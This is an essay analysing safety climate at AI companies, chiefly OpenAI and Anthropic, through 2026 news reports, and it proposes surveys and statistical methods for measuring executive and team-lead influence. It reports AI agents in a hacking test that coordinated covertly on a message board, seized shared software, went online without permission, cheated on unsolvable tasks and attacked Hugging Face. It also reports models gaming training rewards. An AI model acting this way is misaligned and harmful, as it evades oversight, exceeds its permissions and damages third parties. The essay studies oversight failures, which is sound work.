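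Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This decision is stronger evidence for the declared priority, and the reported reason was a test result rather than a public accident, although OpenAI was under close scrutiny by then. The decision also depended on people below the executives, who had to find the problem and report the results in a way that worried the executives.

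Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar pauses after incidents at Anthropic. The company stopped external tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills, briefly stopped internal tests, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Anthropic also lists decisions from before the incidents. In February it threw away three days of training because the model had begun to earn rewards in unintended ways. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments (the simulated tasks used to train models) for about a month. In the same period it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

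Several decisions that required sacrifices, made over several months, are better evidence than one, because people judge a priority from the pattern across events. But Anthropic chose which decisions to describe, after an embarrassing summer. Its executives could have published the same list if they had favoured safety over speed in only three of ten conflicts between the two.

It is also unclear how much of this came from the executives. Anthropic says that its security team "proactively directed" the April effort, which took precedence over other work, including research. The team presumably needed the executives' agreement to take 150 engineers away from their products. If so, the team pushed for the priority and the executives then backed it with people and time, as we would expect if each level depends on the other.

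### A reorganization that OpenAI disputes

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and had given its work to senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated this and later added OpenAI's denial. OpenAI says that the team still exists and that the research leaders for each type of risk report to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added the denial.

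Both sides accept that different senior people now handle biological risks and cyberattacks. Safety climate depends more on whom the assessors report to day to day than on this division. A team lead who has to finish a model by a deadline has a reason to keep his team's tests for biological risks short. He has less reason if his boss is the head of safety, who will ask about the tests as well as the deadline.

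If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI may have done roughly the opposite of the Nicaraguan sugar mill, which moved its foremen out of the production departments, but by OpenAI's account little has changed in this respect. The reorganization therefore can't be used as evidence for or against OpenAI's commitment to its declared priorities. It does illustrate that only executives can decide what team leads are responsible for and whom they answer to.

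### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes their roles. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the attack independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

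All three have said publicly what reason OpenAI gave them.

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | Employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it |

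Korbak believes the real reason was that he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

OpenAI gives a different account in a public statement, which The Indian Express (2026) prints in full. The company says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three describe. It also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI has not disclosed what the violations were.

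Even METR's role in the dismissals is unclear. Forlini writes that OpenAI did not link them to communication with METR. But KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company said the mishandling of information "went beyond" the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that the mishandling included that work.

Three weeks earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators more access to the company. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for talking to such evaluators, or for his warnings, its executives contradicted their own policy. But if he and the others broke reasonable confidentiality rules, the dismissals are no evidence of how safety ranks against speed.

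Safety climate depends on what the remaining staff believe, and most of them presumably don't know the details either. A researcher who deals with outside evaluators has to guess which behaviour led to Korbak's dismissal. She may tell evaluators less, even if OpenAI had a good reason for dismissing him. The three say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, but they have an interest in saying so. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader said that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in their letter, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators. How openly staff talk to the next evaluators will be a better test of the safety climate than the memo.

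One severe consequence that everybody hears about, such as a dismissal, may teach staff as much as many mild ones, particularly when nobody explains it. Korbak says that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, and his colleagues are unlikely to forget that soon. The dismissals may therefore be an exception to the argument that frequent, immediate consequences influence people most, which implies that a rare event like a dismissal matters less than a team lead's daily comments.

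Korbak says it was OpenAI's head of safety who told him, and the company's statement came from its research leaders, so senior managers made this decision. What the three employees' immediate supervisors thought of it is not public.

### How staff see their executives

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports what more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies told Axios. Multiple employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Researchers and other employees who knew about the unreleased models feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

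An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even when this was costly, and pointed out that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for better security.

At BP's refineries, too, managers had a more favorable view of safety than the people working under them, so a gap between executives and researchers would not be surprising. But Mills does not say how many of the sources called executives out of touch, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The fear is also about what executives might do, so it suggests that some staff expect their executives to contradict the declared priorities but doesn't show that they have seen it happen.

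Staff at AI companies may also depend less than factory workers on a supervisor to tell them what executives want, because the heads of these companies publish essays, post their views online and speak to employees directly. At a staff meeting in September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival companies, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. Employees who heard this might still ask their team leads whether "alongside rival companies" meant that nothing would change until the rivals agreed.

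The same report describes staff influencing executives. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned that month and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Employees at several AI companies then urged their executives to pause development. Four days after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress.

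The employees may have influenced Amodei, or he may already have been working on the essay. Either way, many employees had evidently formed their opinions among themselves. According to The Irish Times, an Anthropic employee told colleagues that Coxon had only said publicly what they were all already saying. None of the three supervisor roles describes this, but it fits the expectation that experts who can easily find other jobs will listen to one another and put pressure on executives.

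David Robinson, OpenAI's former Safety Transparency Lead, criticized the company's safety culture as a whole rather than either level of management. He left after more than three years and then wrote an essay for The Atlantic, which Tom's Hardware summarizes in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He argued that OpenAI fixes problems only after they emerge, and that it should learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where a single failure is not supposed to cause a disaster.

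Robinson's complaint is about safety culture in the strict sense, because it concerns an assumption that people may share without discussing. A company with sincere executives and strict team leads could score well on a safety climate survey even if they all assumed that trial and error is an acceptable way to discover dangers. Robinson's account is therefore not evidence that anyone amplified, filtered or contradicted a policy.

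Robinson also thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but said events inside the company moved so fast that this was nearly impossible. If so, he had little influence over its priorities. This is only weak evidence about team leads, because someone with "lead" in their title may not supervise anyone.

OpenAI has faced similar complaints before. In May 2024 the company disbanded its Superalignment team, which had been researching safety for AI systems far more intelligent than people. Both team leads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* quotes Leike as writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) reports that Leike called for cultural change and described disagreements that had reached a breaking point.

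Leike accused OpenAI's leaders of contradicting what they said about safety. He led a research team, so although The National calls him an executive, he was closer to a middle manager or supervisor who disagreed with the people above him. Some supervisors in Zohar and Luria's research protected their teams from poor priorities higher up. If Leike's account is accurate, he could not do this for long. Executives can also dissolve a team at any time. His complaint describes OpenAI more than two years before the Hugging Face attack, so it is not evidence of how the company works now.

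### Projects that start without permission

There is far less evidence about team leads, and the most detailed description of everyday work comes from one engineer. Calvin French-Owen, who worked on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, described the company in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) after leaving. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* recounts that when he arrived, he asked about the plan for the next quarter and learned there was none.

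Projects usually began when a few people started work without asking permission, and others joined if the idea looked promising. Three or four different prototypes of Codex existed before the company decided to launch one. The head of Codex used to tell French-Owen to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive".

This describes discretion, not what anyone did with a safety policy, so it is not an example of amplifying, filtering or contradicting one. It supports the suspicion that researchers hold some of the discretion in AI research, leaving their team leads with less than one might expect. Colleagues gain influence too, because if people are free to join whatever looks promising, a safety project will get done only if enough of them find it promising. French-Owen did say that many people worked on safety, including the risks of biological weapons and self-harm, although OpenAI published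 little of that work.

A researcher who can build a prototype without permission may still have to run safety tests and get approval from several people before releasing it. French-Owen does not describe a team lead who enforced or waived a check. He did see how quickly work could move after the company had made a decision. According to The Vanguard USA, a small team built Codex in seven weeks. That leaves little time to follow up odd test results, but we do not know whether the team got any such results.

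OpenAI has since removed some of this discretion. It now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model can use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Who saw the warning signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report on the attack contains the best public evidence about decisions made below the executive level. The agents were supposed to work separately but had been leaving one another messages in shared software. Staff noticed signs of this several times before the attack.

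| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board in early July |
| 27 June | On-call staff | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to a test whose agents were using the board | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
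| 5 July | Incident responders | Agents had taken control of the shared software | Took it offline, repaired it and let tests resume on 7 July |
| 19 July | Security staff, after an alert | Unusual use of internal credentials | Investigated and began stopping the tests |

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, about two weeks after the on-call staff let the test continue and more than six weeks after the internal team's observation.

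The events of late May look like upward filtering, since a team had the information and the leaders responsible for responding did not. But this could have happened in at least three ways. The team lead may have thought the messages were harmless and not reported them. He may have reported them to a manager who did nothing. Or nobody on the team may have realized what they had seen.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, interprets the episode as a decision not to interfere and not to tell anyone higher up. OpenAI says only that the team observed the activity and that the leaders were unaware of the board and its significance. The result can plausibly be described as filtering, but there is no evidence that a team lead chose to filter the information.

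The decision of 27 June is easier to interpret because the on-call staff knew the agents were using a message board and still advised against stopping the test. They may have had a reason that seemed good at the time. The test was meant to show how well models could hack, so suspicious network activity was to be expected, and an alert would have been easy to explain away.

The on-call staff also did not clearly contradict a policy. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart, which suggests that the rules had been unclear. BP had similarly left its plant managers to work out for themselves what it expected on process safety. If executives do not say who can stop a test, they are partly responsible when nobody stops it. The decision therefore shows wide discretion rather than any of the three roles.

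OpenAI's two accounts also differ slightly in tone. The technical report says some early signals "could" have led to a faster response, while the summary published the same day says they "should" have.

Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, it seems, the activity continued unless somebody made the case for stopping. This is an example of executives reducing discretion through a detailed procedure, although staff still have to decide what counts as a false alarm.

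OpenAI also says its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but it is less impressive than it sounds because the company had improved the system using what it learned from this attack. An alert's usefulness also depends on how staff respond, and the on-call staff had received one two weeks before the break-in.

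### Who set up the tests

The way OpenAI set up the test probably contributed to the attack. The test contained 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When agents could not solve their task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat, and they attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold something useful.

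The test also ran without the monitoring that OpenAI already used for much of its training and for most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI describes this choice as something "we" did, which doesn't identify who made it. A research manager may have left the monitoring out because it was inconvenient, or executives may not have provided enough computing power to monitor everything. The public evidence doesn't show which happened, so it doesn't show whether a supervisor amplified, filtered or contradicted executives' priorities.

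For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for improvement or the earlier incidents during training, so it does not settle the matter.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked METR to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the period as 26 June to 13 July but adds that nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later. Both periods exclude the observation in late May. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

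The public therefore has only OpenAI's word on who knew what. Whoever at OpenAI set the limits of METR's work also limited what outsiders could learn about the company's managers. METR also says that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgments about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

An outside evaluator set up the test in Anthropic's July disclosure, and neither Anthropic's executives nor its team leads supervised the evaluator's staff. The evaluator had left an internet connection open by mistake, while the model's instructions said that it had none. Anthropic has since asked its outside testers to commit to a list of practices, such as checking before every test that the environment is sealed, and checking that each task can be solved.

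Nobody at Anthropic appears to have held back a warning, because nobody had noticed a problem. A letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar says the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own accident. Until then, it had generally checked only a sample of its test records.

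None of the three roles applies here either. In April, Anthropic also froze its training environments and put security ahead of other work. Executives had apparently made safety a high priority, but that did not help with outside tests, which Anthropic says the effort had missed.

### Flags that reviewers dismissed

The closest public parallel to a supervisor who waives a check also comes from Anthropic. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged environments that seemed faulty, such as those where a model could earn rewards by cheating, and a person then decided whether the fault was real. Anthropic admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

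Anthropic wanted to remove faulty environments, and the reviewers in effect filtered this priority by carrying it out only in part. But they may have made honest mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 environments are faulty, and that the monitor flags 90 of them, along with 90 of the 900 sound ones. Half of all flags are then false alarms. A reviewer who has to clear 180 flags in a busy week will soon get used to dismissing them. If he wrongly dismisses a third of the 90 correct flags, 30 faulty environments will stay in training, in addition to the 10 that the monitor missed.

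Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone pressed the reviewers to work faster or whether their team leads checked their decisions. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which leaves reviewers less discretion. It also wants to make the monitors more accurate, which would give reviewers less reason to distrust them.

The April freeze dealt with the same problem by removing the time pressure, much like a later delivery date in the bottling plant. Anthropic asked environment owners to spend the month testing and repairing their environments, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

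This is probably the best example from an AI company of how the levels depend on each other. Whoever ordered the freeze gave the staff time, but the staff still had to use it well, and some reviewers later made decisions that let faults through. Anthropic published no comparison between teams, so we cannot tell how much the supervisors of the owners or reviewers contributed.

### Why executives dominate the record

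Executives' decisions about safety are more likely to become public than team leads' decisions, so counting the reported decisions doesn't show which group matters more. When executives stop training a model, the company announces it and journalists write about it, but nobody outside the team hears when a team lead tells a tester to spend another day on some odd answers. Suppose a company's executives make ten major decisions about safety in a year and the press reports eight. Its 200 team leads each face one conflict between safety and the schedule a week, or about 10,000 a year in total, and the press reports five. A reader would know of more decisions by executives than by team leads, even though team leads made far more.

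The few decisions by team leads that become public are also not typical, because the public usually learns of them when something has gone wrong. A team lead who reports a problem early may prevent the accident that would have made the decision public. For example, team leads might receive 1,000 warnings in a year and pass on 950. If five of the 50 they hold back lead to public accidents, and none of the other warnings do, the public record will contain only those five. The lack of public examples of team leads amplifying a safety policy is therefore no evidence that they rarely do so.

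Executives, by contrast, can publicize their good decisions, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their pauses. They also attract most of the public criticism. Someone who resigns over safety is more likely to make the news by accusing a well-known chief executive than an unknown research manager. For employees who stay, criticizing a team lead is also riskier. A lead with eight reports can probably guess which of them spoke to a reporter, while a complaint about "executives" could have come from any of thousands of employees.

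These biases work in different directions, and nobody knows how large they are, so we cannot assume they cancel out. More news articles would not solve the problem, because they would select their cases in the same way. To solve it, researchers would have to ask every team about both levels of management, including teams where nothing has gone wrong.

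## How an AI company could measure the two influences separately

An AI company could learn far more about its own managers than outsiders can from the news. It could ask every team about both levels of management, using a two-level questionnaire like the one for factories, and compare the answers with its records of what the teams did. From one such survey, the company would learn a good deal about team leads but almost nothing about the executives' effect. To measure that effect, it would also have to observe what happens when something changes.

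### Six pairs of statements

Staff would rate each of these sample statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

| Situation | About executives | About the team lead |
|---|---|---|
| A check fails | Our executives delay a training run after a failed safety check, even if this delays the release. | My team lead delays a training run after a failed safety check, even if this delays our work. |
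| Someone finds a flaw | Our executives give credit to people who find a serious flaw just before a launch. | My team lead gives credit to people who find a serious flaw just before a launch. |
| Test results are unclear | Our executives allow extra time to follow up unclear test results, even close to a launch. | My team lead allows extra time to follow up unclear test results, even close to a launch. |
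| There is bad news | Our executives welcome test results that could delay a launch. | My team lead welcomes test results that could delay a launch. |
| Computing power is short | Our executives reserve computing power for safety tests when product teams want it too. | My team lead reserves computing power for safety tests when we want it for other work. |
| Reviews slow people down | Our executives promote people who insist on required safety reviews, even if they finish later. | My team lead gives good ratings to people who insist on required safety reviews, even if they finish later. |

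Every statement concerns a choice that requires giving up time, money or convenience. The two halves of the questionnaire use nearly the same words, so a rating of 4 for the executives means roughly the same as a 4 for the team lead. The questionnaire should also define "executives" as the chief executive and the top management team, or some people will rate their department head.

Each questionnaire statement should cover only one thing. When Beus and colleagues sorted through old questionnaires, they dropped 342 statements for poor wording. One of these said that management "is well-informed about safety problems and it acts quickly to correct them". An employee whose managers know about safety problems but don't correct them quickly cannot answer this accurately.

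Staff also need a "don't know" option, since many testers will never have seen an executive deal with a failed check. If half the company chooses it, that is useful to know, because people can hardly act on priorities they have never been able to observe.

The company could randomly pick two members of each eight-person team to rate the executives and have the other six rate the team lead, so that no one person's mood affects both scores.

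### Outcomes from the company's own records

The survey should not also ask people how safely they work. In the 2017 questionnaire study, work groups' climate scores correlated at 0.80 with their ratings of their own safety behaviour. Beus and colleagues thought this was suspiciously high and suggested that the two sets of questions were too alike and too close together in the survey. They left behaviour out of that part of the analysis.

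An AI company could use these outcomes instead:

- the time between the first sign of an anomaly in the logs and someone's report of it
- the share of required reviews that a team completes before a launch
- the share of dismissed alerts that turn out to be real when someone from another department checks them
- the share of deliberately planted faults that a team reports

The number of anomalies a team reports would be a poor measure, because a good team lead may encourage people to report more. Time to report is better, but it leaves out anomalies that nobody reports. Planted faults solve this problem because the company knows how many there were. It should tell staff in advance that it plants some, or they may feel tricked when they find out. Completed reviews are easy to count, but staff can rush them, so someone should check the quality of a sample.

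Only one of the three organizations in the second part of the 2017 study gave the researchers access to its safety records. The records covered 64 work groups and included leaks, spills and process abnormalities as well as injuries, so they are a reasonable model for anomalies in AI work. Groups with a better climate had fewer incidents in both the six months before the survey and the six months after.

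Incident counts before and after the survey correlated at 0.70, so groups with many incidents before it usually had many afterwards. An AI company should therefore collect outcomes from before and after its own survey and check whether climate predicts a change in them. Otherwise it may find only that teams with difficult work have both more anomalies and lower opinions of their managers.

### What 120 teams can show

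Suppose that a company has 120 teams and that eight people in each rate their team lead. The reliability of a team's average score depends on the number of answers (k) and on ICC(1), the share of the variation in answers that lies between teams:

reliability = k × ICC(1) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1))

With the ICC(1) of 0.17 that Zohar and Luria published for supervisors, the reliability of the average score from a team of eight is 8 × 0.17 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.17), or about 0.62. So about 62% of the variation in team scores would reflect real differences between teams, and the rest would come from who happened to be in each team.

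| ICC(1) | Answers per team | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 0.17 | 6 | 0.55 |
| 0.17 | 8 | 0.62 |
| 0.22 | 8 | 0.69 |

The last row uses the ICC(1) that Beus and colleagues found for work groups. The second row shows how much worse the measurement is when only six people rate the lead.

A reliability of 0.62 is good enough to compare many teams. Suppose the true correlation between a lead's commitment to safety and the share of planted faults the team reports is 0.40. Noise in the team scores would reduce the observed correlation to 0.40 × √0.62, or about 0.32. With 120 teams, the company would detect a correlation of that size more than nine times in ten, though its estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.14 to 0.47.

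The same score is too imprecise to judge an individual team lead. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the true standard deviation between teams is about 0.41 points, but each team's score has a margin of error of about 0.63 points either way. If one lead is truly 0.41 points better than another, the worse lead would still get the higher score nearly one time in five. A company that based bonuses on these scores would often reward the wrong person and would give leads a reason to pressure their teams for higher scores.

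### Why one company cannot show the executives' effect

All 120 teams have the same executives. Suppose that the share of required reviews a team completes before launch depends on both levels like this:

share completed (%) = a + b × E + 5 × S

E is the executives' score, S is the team lead's score, and b is the executives' effect, which the company wants to know. E is 4 for every team. S averages 3, and the average team completes 75% of its reviews, so a + 4b must equal 60.

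If executives have no effect, b is 0 and a is 60. If each extra point for the executives adds 10 percentage points, b is 10 and a is 20. Both versions predict the same result for every team, so the company could not tell them apart with any amount of its own data from a single point in time. But it can estimate the coefficient of 5 on S, because S varies between teams.

Teams will rate the same executives differently. Any "effect" that a statistics program calculates from these differences would only reflect how differently people see the same executives, as in the two-year study of drivers at one trucking company.

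Researchers can measure opinions of executives precisely. Even with an ICC(1) of 0.03, the lowest estimate for the 36 Israeli plants, 240 answers would give a company's score a reliability of about 0.88. However, researchers have too few companies to compare.

With six companies, a correlation between the executives' score and an outcome has to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant. If researchers found a correlation of 0.30, the true value could plausibly be between −0.68 and 0.89. Surveying more teams in each company would barely help, because there would still be only six sets of executives. Researchers would need about 85 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30, and far fewer companies than that build the most advanced models.

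AI companies also differ in age, size, products and much else. A regression on almost any five facts about six companies will fit the outcome perfectly, even if the facts are irrelevant. With so few companies, researchers could not separate the effect of executives' priorities from the effects of the other differences.

### Short surveys around an executive decision

The same executives can act differently over time, so a company can survey staff before and after a major decision and compare each team with itself. Two members of each team could answer a few questions each week, so that everyone answers about once a month. With 240 answers a week, the company would usually detect a change of a quarter of a point in its average score.

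Other events can interfere with such measurements. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), Altman's staff meeting took place in the same week as Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. If OpenAI employees' opinion of their executives had risen that week, no one could have said which event caused it.

A staggered start would be much better. Suppose the executives decide that no team has to launch until it has followed up every unclear test result. They apply the rule to 60 randomly chosen teams now and to the other 60 in three months. For those three months, executives treat the two halves differently, so even a single company can estimate the effect of the decision. The estimate would cover only this rule, not everything executives do, and it would be too low if the waiting teams heard about the rule and started following it early.

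The same trial could test whether the executives' effect depends on the team lead. Suppose the rule raises the share of planted faults that teams report by 20 percentage points under leads who scored above the median before the trial, and by 5 points under the others. With ten planted faults per team before the rule and ten after, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 16 points, so it could be due to chance. Twenty faults per team in each period would reduce the margin to about 11 points. A company with fewer teams would need even more faults per team.

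### New leads and people who change teams

When a team gets a new lead, the executives and most of the team stay the same. If the team's reporting then speeds up or slows down relative to teams that kept their leads, the new lead is a likely cause. But companies often replace a lead after a bad spell, and teams tend to recover from those anyway. Changes of lead caused by parental leave or a move to another city are more informative, because they have little to do with how the team was doing.

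A sharper test uses the new lead's score from a previous team. Suppose a lead who scored 4.2 takes over from one who scored 3.1. Because the scores have a reliability of only 0.62, the real difference is probably about 0.62 × 1.1, or 0.7 points. If leads determine group-level climate, the team's score should rise by about that much and its outcomes should improve, but little will change if the team's own habits matter more.

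People who change teams allow another comparison, because the same person, with the same temperament, works under two leads. If 10% of the 960 staff change teams, the company has 96 such cases each year. It can check whether testers report anomalies more slowly after they move from a strict lead to a lax one, and faster after the opposite move. People often move to get away from a lead they dislike, so their ratings may rise just because they are relieved. Relief is less likely to affect the logs.

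These moves can also show whether team leads influence what people think of executives. If a tester rates the same executives a point higher after changing teams, and people who stayed on their teams do not, her old or new lead has probably affected her opinion.

### Small teams and fear of reprisal

Survey answers from a team of eight offer little anonymity. Mint's *More than half of India's AI workers expect layoffs soon* describes a survey of 1,552 workers by Blind, an anonymous community app. Blind left companies with fewer than ten responses out of its comparison. An AI company that applied the same minimum to its teams of eight would have to hide the results of all 120 teams.

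Removing names is not enough to keep survey answers anonymous. If a questionnaire asks how long people have worked at the company, the only newcomer in a team is easy to identify. If all eight people in a team give their lead a 1, the lead knows how each of them answered. Repeated surveys can also reveal one person's answer. Suppose a team of eight gives an average of 3.00, one person leaves, and the other seven then give an average of 3.29. If those seven answered as before, the lead can work out that the person who left gave a 1.

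Following people between teams makes confidentiality harder to protect, because somebody has to know who gave which answers. Outside researchers should hold that information and give the company results only for groups of, say, five teams. The company could then learn how much its team leads matter in general, but not which of them are lax.

Employees may still hold back concerns. In *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Tamme and colleagues, 2026), employees of a consulting firm filled in a short survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. An employee gave a favourable rating and then voiced a substantive concern in 20% to 41% of the 44 sessions, depending on how "favourable" was defined. Employees also softened their concerns, and how much they protected themselves depended on how legitimate they thought the exercise was.

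People probably fear a harsh lead more than a kind one, so fear would raise some teams' scores more than others and distort comparisons between teams. Suppose two leads deserve a 2 and a 4, and the first lead's team adds a point out of fear. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1, which makes team leads look less influential than they are.

The company could estimate part of this effect by randomly sending half its staff a survey run by its human resources department and the other half the same survey run by a university. If the university's version produces lower scores, fear of the company is the likely reason. The comparison would not detect any fear that people feel in both versions.

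For the most sensitive questions, each person could toss a coin in private, answer truthfully on heads and say "yes" on tails, so that a "yes" incriminates nobody. If 65% of the company answers "yes", about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 15% come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 30%. With 960 people, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. For a team of eight it would be more than 60, so this method is useful only for the company as a whole.

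### Scores for what companies write

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a public comparison of AI companies' safety climates, though it scores only documents: the safety frameworks of 12 companies, rated from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. Three of the criteria concern risk culture. They cover the tone leaders set, attention to risk in daily work, and whether staff can speak up.

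Anthropic scored 50%, 50% and 90% on these. It scored high on speaking up because it promises to let staff report breaches of the framework anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. OpenAI scored 25% on speaking up because it mentions a whistleblower policy in its framework but does not promise there to protect people who use it. On daily work, NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%, while eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

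As Stelling and colleagues make clear, these scores measure declared priorities, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI scored 50% for its leaders' tone, partly because it wrote in its framework that it "seriously considers safety and security". Yet Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a model card (a document about the model and its test results), although it had promised to share such results. None of the three criteria rates team leads separately from executives. Anthropic's scores are based on the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company has since rewritten.

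The scores could still be useful alongside a climate survey. If a company scored 90% for its promises about speaking up but its staff said nobody dares to speak up, researchers would have measured the gap between declared and enacted priorities.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects companies to have a healthy risk culture. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this includes letting staff challenge decisions and regularly telling them how the company protects whistleblowers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that the code's examples include reporting channels that people use and that get a proper response. To find out whether people use a channel, a company would need to ask staff or check internal records, because a written policy shows only that the channel exists.

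Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose in *Affirmative safety* that developers of high-risk AI present evidence to regulators that their systems are safe, which could include evidence about safety culture. A climate survey would be an obvious source. But if permission to release a model depended on the survey scores, executives would have a strong reason to want high scores, and staff would know this.

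### Surveys of people who work on AI

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analyses the concerns of nearly 4,000 AI researchers. The most frequent was malicious use of AI, which 10.6% mentioned. The survey covers what researchers worry about, but it doesn't measure safety climate, such as whether their managers would delay a launch over those worries.

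A survey by the marketing firm Movchan Agency comes closer. Its main finding, reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), was that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. The headline mentions only safety, but the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so the 82% would include someone who let an exaggerated sales claim pass without comment.

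The figure also covers anyone who has ever kept quiet, so it doesn't show how often this happens. If each worker had a 5% chance of keeping quiet in any given month, then after 33 months about 82% would have done so at least once and about half more than once, which is close to the 54% the survey reports. The result is therefore compatible with workplaces where people usually speak up, and with much worse ones. How far it applies to the companies that build the most advanced models depends on who answered, since "AI workers" could include people at any firm that uses AI.

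When asked why they had kept quiet, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing shares in their company. A team lead usually has no direct control over either, which suggests that executives' power over careers and pay can silence people even in a small meeting. But a bad report from a lead may prompt executives to use that power, so a worker who fears losing her shares may also fear her lead. To separate the two influences, the survey would have to ask who was in the meeting and whose reaction people feared.
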